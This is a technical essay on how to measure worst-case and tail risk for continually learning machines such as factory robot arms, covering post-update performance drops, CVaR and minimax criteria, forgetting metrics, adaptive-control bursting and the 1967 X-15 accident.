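Many people in robotics and continual learning think a short drop in performance can outweigh a better average. De Lange and colleagues call for measures of worst-case performance because learners will work in the real world. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the Italian robot maker Generative Bionics, insists that being clever on average does not make a machine safe in the worst case (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

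One objection is that expected harm is itself an average. The ten-minute drop makes the arm dangerous because it is both deep and long, while the one-second drop is equally deep but nearly harmless. Rejecting the second learner because of its worst moment means choosing the frozen arm, which has more than twice as many expected injuries and may get worse as motors wear and products change. This objection seems right as far as it goes, since depth alone is a poor reason to reject a learner.

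The disadvantages of not learning still need to be weighed carefully. When a nuclear plant breaks one of its operating conditions, the NRC lets the plant's operators compare the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run. It adds that a large risk on one side should not justify relaxing a rule until the operators have looked for ways to reduce that risk. An obvious way to reduce the arm's risk would be to keep it still for ten minutes after each update while the learner recovered on stored data. The arm would lose 0.17% of its working time and keep nearly all the benefit of learning. An aircraft in flight could not do this, and even the arm would need a reliable way to detect that the drop was over.

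People who favour worst-case criteria often point out that harm such as a crushed hand is irreversible, even when accuracy recovers. This is a good argument against averaging accuracy, where 99 good hours seem to make up for a bad one. It is much weaker against averaging harm, because later good performance never reduces N(T).

A better argument is that harm rarely rises in proportion to error. An arm that always moves 0.1 metres per second too fast has the same mean speed error as one that is exact 90% of the time and 1 metre per second too fast for the rest. But collision energy grows with the square of speed, so if it depended only on the excess speed, the second arm's average collision energy would be ten times as high. Clearances have a similar effect. A one-centimetre error lasting an hour and a 60-centimetre error lasting one minute of that hour have the same average, but if a worker's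 hand is ten centimetres away, the arm would reach it only during the larger error. Machines with the same mean error can therefore differ greatly in mean harm, though calculating the harm properly and then averaging it solves this problem.

Timing can also make an estimate of expected harm far too low. A learner's performance tends to drop when conditions change, which is often when people are most exposed. After a switch from cartons to iron fittings, workers may reach in repeatedly to clear jams. If they did so ten times as often as usual, λ during the drop would be ten times as high and the break-even length would shrink from 11 seconds to about one. Multiplying the average number of reaches by the average chance of a dangerous movement would miss this, because the two rise together. To account for this, the FAA has analysts combine the highest values of such factors wherever they expect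 them to coincide. The NRC asks plants whether they have scheduled voluntary equipment outages for when they expect bad weather.

A whole fleet is different because the average can be correct and still not show whether injuries would happen together. Imagine 1,000 robot arms, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone after an update. If the arms learn separately, the expected number of injuries is one per round of updates, and ten or more would occur about once in ten million rounds. If all the arms receive the same update and fail together, the expected number is still one, but 999 rounds in 1,000 pass without any injury and the remaining round injures 1,000 people. A factory, a hospital or an insurer would not regard these two cases as equivalent.

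Shared updates can also raise expected harm. When arms update one after another, operators can stop the rollout after the first injury, but when all the arms update at once, the others are already running the same update by then. The NRC lists staggered testing of duplicate equipment among its ways to offset added risk. The FAA treats failures within one aeroplane as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and the same approach seems sensible for a fleet that shares one set of parameters.

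Perhaps the best reason for extra caution is that λ is not well known. Even at 10⁻³ per hour, a ten-minute drop causes only one expected failure per 6,000 updates, so a single arm would need about 68 years of continuous running to produce one. The figure for the drop will therefore come mostly from simulation and judgement. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review of the FAA's method, recommends reporting percentiles and similar measures of uncertainty alongside average risks. The range might be narrow for a frozen arm with a long service record, but for the learner it could easily include the break-even point.

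### The average, the worst case and the worst few per cent

A risk measure reduces a distribution of possible losses to one number. Expected loss takes the mean. Strict minimax uses only each option's largest possible loss and chooses the option for which it is smallest. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone describe these as risk neutrality and extreme risk aversion. They also warn that the common shortcut of keeping the mean and inflating the losses assigned to bad outcomes until the robot looks careful enough can produce irrational behaviour.

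Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 5% it averages the worst one in 20. *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) describes how CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches 0 and equals the ordinary mean at α = 1. Some authors label the same quantity by the fraction they leave out, so what one paper calls 5% CVaR may be called 95% CVaR in another.

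An invented example shows how the three criteria can disagree. Suppose the arm could face any of 100 equally likely product changes, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. The frozen controller causes 4 units of harm in each of 95 changes and 20 in each of the other five. A fast learner causes 1 unit in each of 95 changes, 30 in each of four and 40 in one. A slow learner causes 2 units in each of 95 changes, 10 in each of four and 40 in one.

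| Controller | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4.80 | 20 | **20** |
| Fast learner | **2.55** | 32 | 40 |
| Slow learner | 2.70 | **16** | 40 |

The best controller (in bold) differs by criterion. The fast learner is narrowly best by mean. The slow learner is best by CVaR because it halves the harm in the worst 5% of cases, although its average is 0.15 worse than the fast learner's. The frozen controller is best by minimax because of a single case in 100, and would still be best if that case were one in a billion.

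Minimax is a poor guide because it ignores how likely the worst case is. *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Service Robots to Minimize Risk of Patient Falls* (2020) considers a hospital robot that brings patients a walking frame. Under a strict worst-case rule, the robot might advise patients never to leave bed, or it might fetch the frame every time anyone stirred and drain its battery before someone at high risk of falling needed it. The paper instead uses a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. For the arm, minimax often can't rank the options, because any controller able to move the arm at full speed could in principle drive it into a worker, and the rule would favor leaving the arm switched off.

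CVaR also helps when the estimated probabilities are wrong. *RAP* (2022) explains that minimising CVaR is equivalent to minimising the mean under the worst distribution in a set of altered ones. At α = 5%, the set includes every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the original estimate did. This offers some protection to an engineer who has underestimated how often deep drops occur.

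For very rare failures, though, the choice of α matters a great deal. In the example of the arm with the ten-minute drop, suppose a 100-hour cycle counts as 1 if it contains a dangerous failure and 0 if it does not. The chance of a 1 is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the learner and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the frozen arm. The worst 5% of cycles include every failure and many harmless cycles, so CVaR is exactly 20 times the mean for both controllers. The learner is still 34 times worse, as it was when comparing means, so CVaR adds no information. With α below 5 × 10⁻⁶, CVaR is 1 for both controllers and, like minimax, cannot distinguish them.

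CVaR is most useful where outcomes vary in size, such as the lengths of drops or the harm done across a fleet. For the total number of similar injuries, the integral of λ(t) is simpler and just as good. The most defensible combination is probably a limit on expected harm, a ceiling on the rate at any moment, and CVaR for outcomes that vary in size.

### Worst over what?

"Worst case" means little unless its range is stated. It can mean a learner's lowest performance over time, such as the bottom of a drop after an update, or the hardest situation that one version of the controller could meet, such as a heavy box combined with a worn motor and a worker leaning in. A frozen controller must also be searched for weak spots, but one search remains valid until the next release. Each update of a learner can create new weak spots, so in principle the search must be repeated every 100 hours.

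The order of tasks matters because larger changes tend to cause deeper drops, as they did with the rotated digits. An arm that moves from light cartons to heavy cartons and then to iron may have smaller drops in performance than one that goes directly from light cartons to iron. Ten product lines can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, which is too many to test, and the order a factory expects may cause much smaller drops than the worst one.

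Training runs can also differ, even with the same data, because networks start from random parameters and the order of training examples is often random. De Lange and colleagues averaged their main results over five runs, which is reasonable for showing that drops occur but weak evidence about rare bad runs. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, there is a 95% chance that five runs will include no bad ones, and a 61% chance that 50 runs will include none. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

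Researchers in reinforcement learning already measure some of these things separately. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that defend computer networks, adapts measures by Chan and colleagues from *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). Two track how much performance varies, one over time during training and the other between training runs. Another applies CVaR to repeated trials of an agent whose training has finished. That last measure holds the agent's parameters fixed, so it suits a frozen model, but a continual learner could score well on it and become dangerous right after its next update.

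Hostile data is a different problem because an opponent chooses the case. De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data stream could use sudden shifts to cause brief but substantial drops in performance. A saboteur might feed odd items onto the arm's conveyor just before an update, then wait for a worker to approach. Engineers can't estimate how often a saboteur would use such sequences from how often they usually occur. Here minimax makes sense after all, as long as engineers first state what the opponent can change.

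## How to measure the worst moment of a learner's life

After engineers state which times, conditions and training runs they care about, they still have to reduce a learner's record to a few numbers. Their choice of numbers matters a great deal, as an invented record for the robot arm shows. The arm can already pack cartons. It then trains for four minutes on bottles and four minutes on iron fittings, replaying older products throughout. Once a minute, engineers test a copy of its network on every product so far and note the percentage of items it handles correctly.

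| Minute | Cartons | Bottles | Iron fittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | – | – |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | – |
| 3 | 85 | 92 | – |
| 4 | 90 | 95 | – |
| 5 | 30 | 57 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| 7 | 80 | 85 | 97 |
| 8 | 88 | 91 | 97 |

### Six scores from one record

Let A_k(t) be the accuracy on task k at minute t, e_k the minute when training on task k ends, and K the number of tasks, here three. Average accuracy (ACC), the usual headline score, is the mean over all tasks at the very end:

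ACC = (1/K) Σ A_k(e_K) = (88 + 91 + 97)/3 = 92.0%

Average forgetting (FORG) is the mean loss on earlier tasks between the end of their own training and the end of the record:

FORG = 1/(K − 1) Σ [A_k(e_k) − A_k(e_K)], for k < K, = (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points

Both scores use only tests run at the ends of tasks, so they would be the same if the arm had never mishandled a carton in between.

De Lange and colleagues therefore proposed average minimum accuracy (min-ACC), which takes the lowest accuracy on each earlier task after its training ended and averages those minima:

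min-ACC = 1/(K − 1) Σ min A_k(t), for k < K and e_k < t ≤ e_K, = (30 + 57)/2 = 43.5%

Their worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) combines this with the accuracy on the newest task, so that a learner can't score well simply by refusing to learn:

WC-ACC = A_K(e_K)/K + (1 − 1/K) min-ACC = 97/3 + (2/3 × 43.5) = 61.3%

At the end of a task, WC-ACC is a lower bound on ACC, the final average, but not on the arm's accuracy at any given moment. At minute 5, for example, the arm handled only 30% of cartons correctly.

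Windowed forgetting (WFʷ) does not depend on when one task ended and the next began, which suits a stream whose changes nobody announces. It finds the largest fall on each task within any w consecutive tests, then averages over tasks:

WFʷ = (1/K) Σ max [A_k(s) − A_k(t)], for s < t < s + w

With w = 2, the largest falls are 60 points for cartons, 38 for bottles and 0 for iron fittings, so the score is 32.7 points. A window that covers the whole record also includes the cartons' fall from 96% to 30%, which raises the score to 34.7.

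In their study of classification heads, the final layers that pick a category, Łapacz and colleagues divided each drop by the accuracy just before the switch. For an old task k during training on task j, the normalised stability gap is

SG = [A_k(e_{j−1}) − min A_k(t)] / A_k(e_{j−1}), for e_{j−1} < t ≤ e_j

The learner loses 58% of its accuracy on cartons when it starts learning bottles. When it starts learning iron fittings, it loses 67% of its accuracy on cartons and 40% on bottles. The mean of the three losses is 55%. Dividing each loss by the starting accuracy makes weak and strong learners comparable, but it also makes a fall from 10% to 5% count the same as a fall from 90% to 45%. Łapacz and colleagues also point out that the score ignores recovery, so a learner that drops to zero and regains everything still scores badly. They tested only once per full pass through a task's data, which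 is roughly every 80 updates or more on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, so they may well have missed the lowest accuracies.

### How deep, how long, how much in total

None of these six scores measures how long a drop lasts. Four simpler quantities describe a drop more fully, and the cartons' drop at minute 5 illustrates them.

The depth is the distance from the earlier level to the lowest point, here 90 − 30 = 60 points. The duration is the time spent below some tolerance. If engineers tolerate 95% of the earlier level, or 85.5%, the arm is below it at minutes 5, 6 and 7 and back above it at minute 8, which gives about three minutes. The time to recover runs from the change itself, at minute 4, and is therefore about four minutes. The area is the shortfall added up over time:

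area = ∫ [A_before − A(t)] dt ≈ 101 percentage-point minutes

when straight lines join the tests. That equals about one minute of complete failure. If ten cartons a minute had been arriving, the arm would have mishandled about ten more than usual. Of the four quantities, area is the closest to expected harm, because extra harm is proportional to it if every mishandled item carries the same risk.

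All four depend on a baseline. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) compares mean performance in a window after a change with the mean in an equal window before it. Recovery time runs from the change until performance first regains the earlier mean. For the cartons, with a four-minute window, the mean falls from 71.25% to 64.5%, a loss of under 7 points, and recovery comes at minute 7. The loss looks small because the "before" window still contains the previous drop, so frequent drops would make each new one look milder. The formula is also weak when applied to single items rather than batches, because one correct item is then enough to count as recovery.

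Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, get a cleaner baseline by running the same learner on three streams. Two never change, for example ratings of red wine and of white wine, and the third shifts gradually from one to the other. The learner's performance curves on the unchanging streams show what it can achieve undisturbed. Duration is the time from when the third curve falls below 95% of the old stream's performance until it reaches 95% of the new stream's, as a share of the whole stream. Maximum loss is the third curve's largest relative shortfall below the lower of the other two curves. The arm's makers could make this comparison in simulation, but a factory has no identical arm working under unchanged conditions.

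Time to recover has been hard to measure in practice. Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tried to track whether learners recovered faster as they gained experience. According to *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), the attempt failed because some systems never regained their old level, the scores were noisy, and it was unclear which earlier level to compare with. The programme's measure of lasting retention worked, but only 3 of 18 system configurations met its standard of no forgetting on average.

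*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark whose recovery score also covers learners that never recover. It tests language-model agents that keep written notes about a changing environment. Their parameters stay fixed, so this is a different kind of learning, but the same scoring can be used here. If an agent's notes are first fully correct at the τ-th of L tasks after a change, it scores 100(L − τ + 1)/L, and if they never are, it scores zero. The arm, back within tolerance at the fourth of four tests, would score 25. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna scored almost the same on the first task after a change (30.3 and 30.1 out of 100) but 44.9 and 49.8 for recovery, which supports reporting first-task performance and recovery separately. However, the formula counts only the first recovery, and a safety engineer would want the learner to stay recovered.

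### What the usual scores leave out

The clearest published contrast comes from Split-MiniImagenet, a set of photographs in 100 categories that De Lange and colleagues divided into 20 tasks. Each task lasted about 200 updates, and the learner replayed old photographs from a store of 10,000. The results are averages over five runs.

| Score | Tested after every update | Tested every 1,000 updates |
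|---|---|---|
| min-ACC | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| WC-ACC | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. With tests after every update, min-ACC was 0.5%, which is worse than guessing among 100 categories.

Most of that contrast appears even with infrequent testing. Testing every 1,000 updates is no more frequent than the customary test at the end of each task, but it still gives a min-ACC of 3.6% because the learner had lasting forgetting of 32.3 points. Frequent testing matters most for a learner that recovers well. On the handwritten digits, testing every 100 updates instead of every update raised the measured min-ACC by 18 points.

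In Rotated-MNIST, an experiment with rotated digits, the largest rotation lowered average accuracy by only 6.6 points but min-ACC by 25.1. Average forgetting also understates the effect of a larger change. When the rotation increased from 60 to 80 degrees, average forgetting rose by 1.1 points, while windowed forgetting over ten tests rose by 5.0.

Sparse testing also makes results depend on luck. On CIFAR-10, De Lange and colleagues found that tests every 100 updates completely missed one task's fall to zero in two of five runs. Windowed forgetting measures its window in tests rather than updates, so a ten-test window covers ten updates in one experiment and 1,000 in another. On Split-MiniImagenet, the ten-test score rose from 56.6 to 60.9 points when the researchers tested a tenth as often. Anyone who publishes this score needs to include the testing interval.

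Testing after every update takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows with each task. De Lange and colleagues suggest letting a second processor test a snapshot of the network while the learner carries on. That works for research, but a live robot arm could move under the tested parameters before the result arrived. Pusch and colleagues saved computation by concentrating their tests in the period after each switch, which is sensible when someone knows when the switch happens.

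### Why a low score is not yet a safety figure

Min-ACC averages the lowest accuracy on each task, so it can hide the worst failure. In the arm's record it is 43.5%, although accuracy on cartons fell to 30%. Researchers usually average over training runs as well. If four runs had minimums of 80% and a fifth fell to zero, the mean would be 64%, which describes none of them. The score also excludes each task until its training has ended, so it leaves out the arm's first attempts at bottles, half of which failed. For safety purposes, researchers should report the minimum over all tasks and runs alongside the average, with the number of runs and tests behind it.

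The lowest of many noisy readings is usually lower than the learner's true worst accuracy. Suppose the arm's true accuracy is a steady 90%, and engineers test it 500 times on 100 fresh items each. Chance alone makes individual readings vary by about 3 points, and the lowest of the 500 will be around 80%, even though the controller never changed. With 1,000 items per test, the lowest will be around 87%.

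De Lange and colleagues found that smaller test sets make the worst moment look worse. On the digits, windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 20.8 points with the full test set, 21.2 with 1,000 items per task and 27.8 with 100. They settled on 1,000. Testing less often makes the worst moment look better, so an evaluation that uses few tests and small test sets may come out about right by accident.

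Engineers can save the parameters that gave the lowest reading and test them again on fresh items. On average, the original reading is at or below the true minimum, and the repeat reading is at or above it because those parameters may not have been the worst. Together, the two readings roughly bracket the true minimum, at least for the moments the engineers tested.

Testing on the learner's training data reduces the need for separate test items but can change the measured forgetting. On Split-MiniImagenet, training photographs gave the same min-ACC as separate test photographs, 0.5%, but windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 79.9 points instead of 64.6. De Lange and colleagues suggest using training data for cautious monitoring, since it tends to overstate forgetting.

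The most serious defect for safety is that accuracy counts every error alike. Two controllers could both fall to 70% accuracy, one by refusing awkward items and the other by throwing them. The DARPA programme deliberately designed its formulas to work with any measure of performance, so engineers could replace accuracy with the closest approach to a person or the peak contact force.

Counting dangerous events is harder. If the arm makes a dangerous movement on one item in 10,000, about nine in ten tests of 1,000 items will contain none. Even if the rate rose tenfold for a few minutes, a typical test in that period would contain only about one event. Continuous quantities such as distance give some warning before the arm touches anyone, which is a good reason to prefer them for tracking short drops in reliability.

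### Tail risk over a training run

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al.) proposes measures for both the ordinary spread of performance and its bad tail. It measures spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which deliberately leaves out extremes. It measures the tail by CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction α.

Two of the tail measures deal with drops during learning. Short-term risk applies CVaR to the changes from one test to the next. For the cartons, the worst quarter of the eight changes consists of falls of 60 and 56 points, with a mean of 58. Long-term risk applies CVaR to the drawdown, a measure from finance that gives the distance below the best performance so far:

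drawdown(t) = R(t) − max R(s), for s ≤ t

where R is performance. The cartons' peak is 96%, so the drawdowns in points are 0, −56, −26, −11, −6, −66, −36, −16 and −8. The mean of the worst third is −52.7. Unlike short-term risk, this also catches a slow slide made of many small losses, and it needs no knowledge of when tasks changed.

These measures distinguish algorithms that have similar ordinary scores. Chan and colleagues ran five algorithms 30 times each on simulated walking, swimming and reaching tasks. During training, SAC and another algorithm, TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC did better on every reliability measure. After training, both did rather poorly on reliability.

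For a machine that learns in service, though, tail risk over time can make a brief, severe drop in performance look small. The arm with a ten-minute drop every 100 hours spends 0.17% of its time in the drop. The worst 5% of moments cover 30 times as long, so a 60-point drop would average out to only 2 points over that time. Measuring over a shorter period around each update avoids this, as does using a much smaller α.

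Chan and colleagues say that long-term risk is comparable only between experiments with the same testing frequency, and that testing frequency does not bias their other measures as long as performance has no cyclical pattern. An arm that updates every 100 hours does have a cyclical pattern, so tests at a fixed point in the cycle could miss every drop. Chan and colleagues tested every 1,000 training steps and averaged recent episodes, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms but far too coarse to detect a drop that lasts a few dozen updates.

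Later work has mostly used the measures to compare algorithms. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) used CVaR of drawdown to judge whether each training run improved steadily. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of simulated epidemic control, combined short-term and long-term risk with measures specific to epidemics. The same algorithm came first with or without the reliability measures. Both that study and the original work convert results into ranks, which can show that one algorithm is steadier than another but not whether either is steady enough.

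Low variation between runs also serves a different purpose in development than in service. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* explains that it lets developers find the best agent with fewer runs. Developers can discard the bad runs, but a learner in service has only one run, and the worker next to it is exposed to that run even if it is a bad one.

### Searching for the worst order of tasks

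Researchers commonly test a learner on three to five random orders of tasks and report the mean. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked how well this works by running every possible order on a small problem. Six image categories, taught in three tasks of two, allow 6!/(2!)³ = 90 different orders.

Training order mattered a great deal for some methods. With EWC, which penalises changes to important parameters, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 images ranged from 12.5%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six categories, to 39.0%. In three random orders, chosen with seeds that researchers often use, EWC's lowest accuracy was 26.2%. This made EWC look safer than another method, DER, whose lowest random result was 24.2%, although DER's true minimum of 16.8% was higher than EWC's. By contrast, RanPAC, which builds on a pre-trained network and compares images with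 category averages, stayed between 98.5% and 98.8% in all 90 orders.

Three orders chosen at random from 90 have only a one-in-30 chance of including the worst. Real problems have many more possible orders, such as about 10⁹² for 100 categories split into ten tasks. Lai and colleagues argue that even estimating the mean to within ten points would take some 20,000 random orders. That seems far too high, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that about 185 are enough for 95% confidence, however many orders exist. Estimating the minimum is harder, because random sampling will almost never find a rare bad order.

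An alternative method, EDGE, deliberately looks for bad orders. It uses a language model trained on captioned images to turn category names into vectors, then uses the vectors to estimate how similar the categories are. To build a hard order, it puts similar categories, such as apples and pears, into the same task, so that each task differs sharply from the next. To build an easy order, it spreads similar categories across tasks. It also includes a random order, for a total of three, so it needs no more training runs than the usual method.

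EDGE found the true minimum of 12.5% for EWC, but its search is a heuristic and can miss the minimum. For DER, the lowest of its three results was 26.4%, almost ten points above the true minimum, and random sampling had found a slightly lower value. For a method called MEMO, EDGE reported 35.7% when the true minimum was 21.8%. Performance can therefore fall at least as low as EDGE reports, and it may fall lower.

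For the arm, product names would be a poor guide to similarity, since an empty steel drum and a full one have nearly the same name. Weight, friction and stiffness would be more sensible. The search would also need a different target. Lai and colleagues looked for the task order with the lowest accuracy after the last task, but that order need not have the deepest drop during training. A safety search would therefore have to test throughout training and rank the orders by the drop's depth, its area or the arm's closest approach to a person.

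## What changes when the learner moves a machine

A robot arm's controller works in a feedback loop. Its commands move the arm, sensors measure the new position, and those measurements become its next inputs. If the arm grips a carton badly, the controller next has to deal with a tilted carton, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still receives the same next photograph.

Feedback can turn a tiny change in the parameters into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a controller corrects a robot arm's position 100 times a second, and each correction leaves 98% of the previous error. After one second, 13% of the original error remains. If an update changes the controller so that each correction leaves 102%, the error grows more than sevenfold in one second. A test that scored single steps would barely distinguish the two controllers.

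A machine can also cause harm before any learning method could respond. An arm moving at one metre per second reaches a hand ten centimetres away in a tenth of a second. If its brakes slow it at five metres per second squared, it needs the whole ten centimetres to stop, and every hundredth of a second of delay adds another centimetre. Song and Kang's hip brace took about a second and a half to apply new parameters. Replay repairs an old skill only after the damage is done, which on a moving machine may include an injury.

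Recovery also does not undo the effects of a failure. In the CartPole and InvertedPendulum study, the pole was reset upright after a fall. With a real machine, a crushed carton remains damaged, and a controller that recovers in mid-swing must still handle the arm's speed.

The learner's errors also shape its training data. An arm that starts dropping cartons collects many examples of dropped cartons and few of normal packing. An arm that works smoothly can be just as troublesome, because it repeats the same movements and collects little data about any others. Control engineers have studied this second problem for decades.

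### Quiet periods and hidden errors

Adaptive control is a branch of engineering in which a controller changes its own parameters during operation. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) starts in the 1950s with the MIT rule, a form of gradient descent. Many later designs adjust the controller to shrink the gap between the machine's response and that of a reference model, a formula for how the machine should respond. This is online learning, usually with only a few parameters.

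A learner that moves a machine can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose an arm needs 10 newton-metres of torque to hold up a carton, and friction in the joint accounts for another 2 when the arm moves. Lifting then takes 12, and lowering takes 8 because friction helps to support the carton. An arm that only lifts measures only the total of 12, so its learner could attribute 6 to weight and 6 to friction and still predict every lift exactly. The first time the arm lowered a carton, the learner would calculate a torque of 6 − 6 = 0, and the carton would fall.

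To rule this out, the arm's movements must be varied enough to separate the parameters. Engineers call this persistent excitation:

∫ w(τ) w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI, over every interval from t to t + T

Here w lists the signals that multiply the parameters, δ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. The condition requires w to vary in every direction within every interval of length T. In the example, w is (1, 1) during lifting and (1, −1) during lowering. Lifting alone doesn't test the direction (1, −1), and the errors in the arm's estimates, −4 and +4, lay in that direction.

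Without enough excitation, noise can slowly push the parameters in untested directions. Engineers call this parameter drift. The error stays small until the machine does something new, then surges. The surge supplies the missing information, and the learner corrects itself. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used algorithms could produce these bursts of error.

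### Drift that ends in instability

Drift can also destroy a control loop. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) describes a simulation of a machine under adaptive control. The control algorithm allowed for the machine's slow response but not for a fast lag of roughly an eighth of a second. The controller had two adjustable gains, which set how strongly it reacted to the target and to the measured output.

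The machine had a constant target and a steady ripple added to its output. The output seemed to settle into a small oscillation, but the algorithm kept raising the feedback gain in response to the remaining error. Raising the gain could never remove the ripple, and eventually the loop became unstable. A standard stability calculation shows that this happens when the gain, which started at a magnitude of 0.65, reaches about 17. In the simplified model behind the algorithm, no gain of that sign is too high, so nothing in the algorithm would stop the gain from rising.

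A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output. If a disturbance destabilizes the loop in one minute, one a tenth the size would take 100 minutes, so a one-hour test would miss the failure. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this slow instability as a new phenomenon, absent from feedback systems with fixed parameters.

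Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not confidently use the existing adaptive control algorithms in practical designs. When the journal version appeared (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), an editor noted that the work had provoked discussion for years. Their conclusion now seems too sweeping for adaptive control as a whole, since engineers later developed more robust designs and the IEEE timeline describes the methods as widely used in industry. However, one common fix creates a new problem.

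### A burst worked through

The repair is a leak, which steadily pulls the gain back towards zero so that it cannot climb for ever. The following is an illustration rather than a model of a particular machine:

y′ = ay − ky

k′ = γy² − σk

The machine's deviation from its target is y. Without control, y grows at the rate a. The controller counteracts this growth with gain k. Any deviation raises k at a speed set by γ, while k also decays at the rate σ. With a = γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the system can rest at k = 1 with a constant deviation of √(σa/γ) = 0.1.

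Suppose that brakes hold the machine still, so y is zero, but the gain keeps leaking. After about 161 time units, k has fallen from 1 to 0.2. The controller is now too weak to stabilize the machine, but y is still zero, so nothing has revealed the problem. When the brakes release, even a tiny disturbance grows exponentially.

The leak hardly matters during the burst itself. Without it, the quantity y² + (a − k)²/γ stays constant, because each term grows exactly as fast as the other shrinks. The deviation peaks when k has climbed back to a, so

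y_peak ≈ (a − k₀)/√γ

where k₀ is the gain at the start of the burst. With k₀ = 0.2 the peak is about 0.8, eight times the steady offset. A nudge of 0.001 reaches this peak after about nine time units. A smaller nudge takes longer but produces nearly the same peak.

An average would hide all of this. If braking after each burst brings k back down to 0.2, the root-mean-square deviation over a full cycle is about 0.085, so the machine that bursts scores slightly better than the one with the steady offset of 0.1.

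Faster learning lowers the peak, but reducing it to a tenth requires a γ 100 times as large. The gain also overshoots to about 1.8 before it starts to leak again, whatever the value of γ. On a machine with a hidden lag like the one Rohrs and colleagues simulated, this overshoot could itself cause instability.

### Why small disturbances can cause large bursts

*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proved a more general result for a wide class of algorithms. When a machine moves only slightly, a tiny disturbance is enough to make its output match that of a machine with different parameters. A good algorithm will fit these data and settle on the wrong parameters. If the machine must then make a full-sized movement in the direction where the right and wrong parameters differ most, the error depends on the size of the movement and the distance between the two sets of parameters,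 but hardly at all on the original disturbance.

This is a constructed worst case, so it doesn't show how often bursts happen. It does show that reducing sensor noise cannot rule them out. Tsakalis also observed that guarantees for adaptive controllers usually covered root-mean-square error, a weak measure that allows short, repeated surges.

He tested several remedies in a simulation that alternated 85 time units of small commands with 15 of larger ones. With a standard algorithm, bursts occurred at the start of each period of larger commands and did not fade over later cycles. A dead zone, which switches off learning when the error is below a threshold, made the bursts much smaller but the tracking less accurate. The best method overall used a second estimator to exclude parameter values inconsistent with the data. It still had a large initial burst, because early on it had too little information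 to exclude much. On a machine near people, the initial burst that supplies this information may injure somebody.

These remedies also assume that the machine stays the same, but continual learners are meant mainly for machines that change. If the machine's true parameters change during a quiet period, the data don't show the change, and a dead zone cannot guarantee a small peak error.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

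NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket plane, 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control systems had to work both in dense air and near the edge of space, where control surfaces have almost no effect. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations at frequencies where instability was likely. It raised the gain when it detected none and lowered the gain when they appeared, so the aircraft flew close to the limit of stability by design. Pilots generally rated the aircraft as good as the other two X-15s or better, especially on re-entry. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* covers flights up to 354,200 feet and mentions problems during development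 with structural resonance and how fast the actuators could move.

On 15 November 1967 the third X-15 broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, written for NASA by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Malfunction lights came on, and Adams lost the systems that damp pitching and rolling. The aircraft drifted sideways while ground control kept telling him he looked good. He switched to manual control with the left-hand stick, but the evidence suggests he forgot to disengage the MH-96 and misread an instrument with two display modes.

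At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. Twenty-nine seconds later, the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. After another seven seconds, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues say that loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 was known to be prone to such oscillations near its maximum gain. They also fault a design that let a controller failure interfere with the pilot's control. But they blame the start of the accident on the arcing experiment, not the adaptive controller. Nobody had been required to test the experiment for flight conditions, and they say the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*,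 likewise trace the loss of control to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures.

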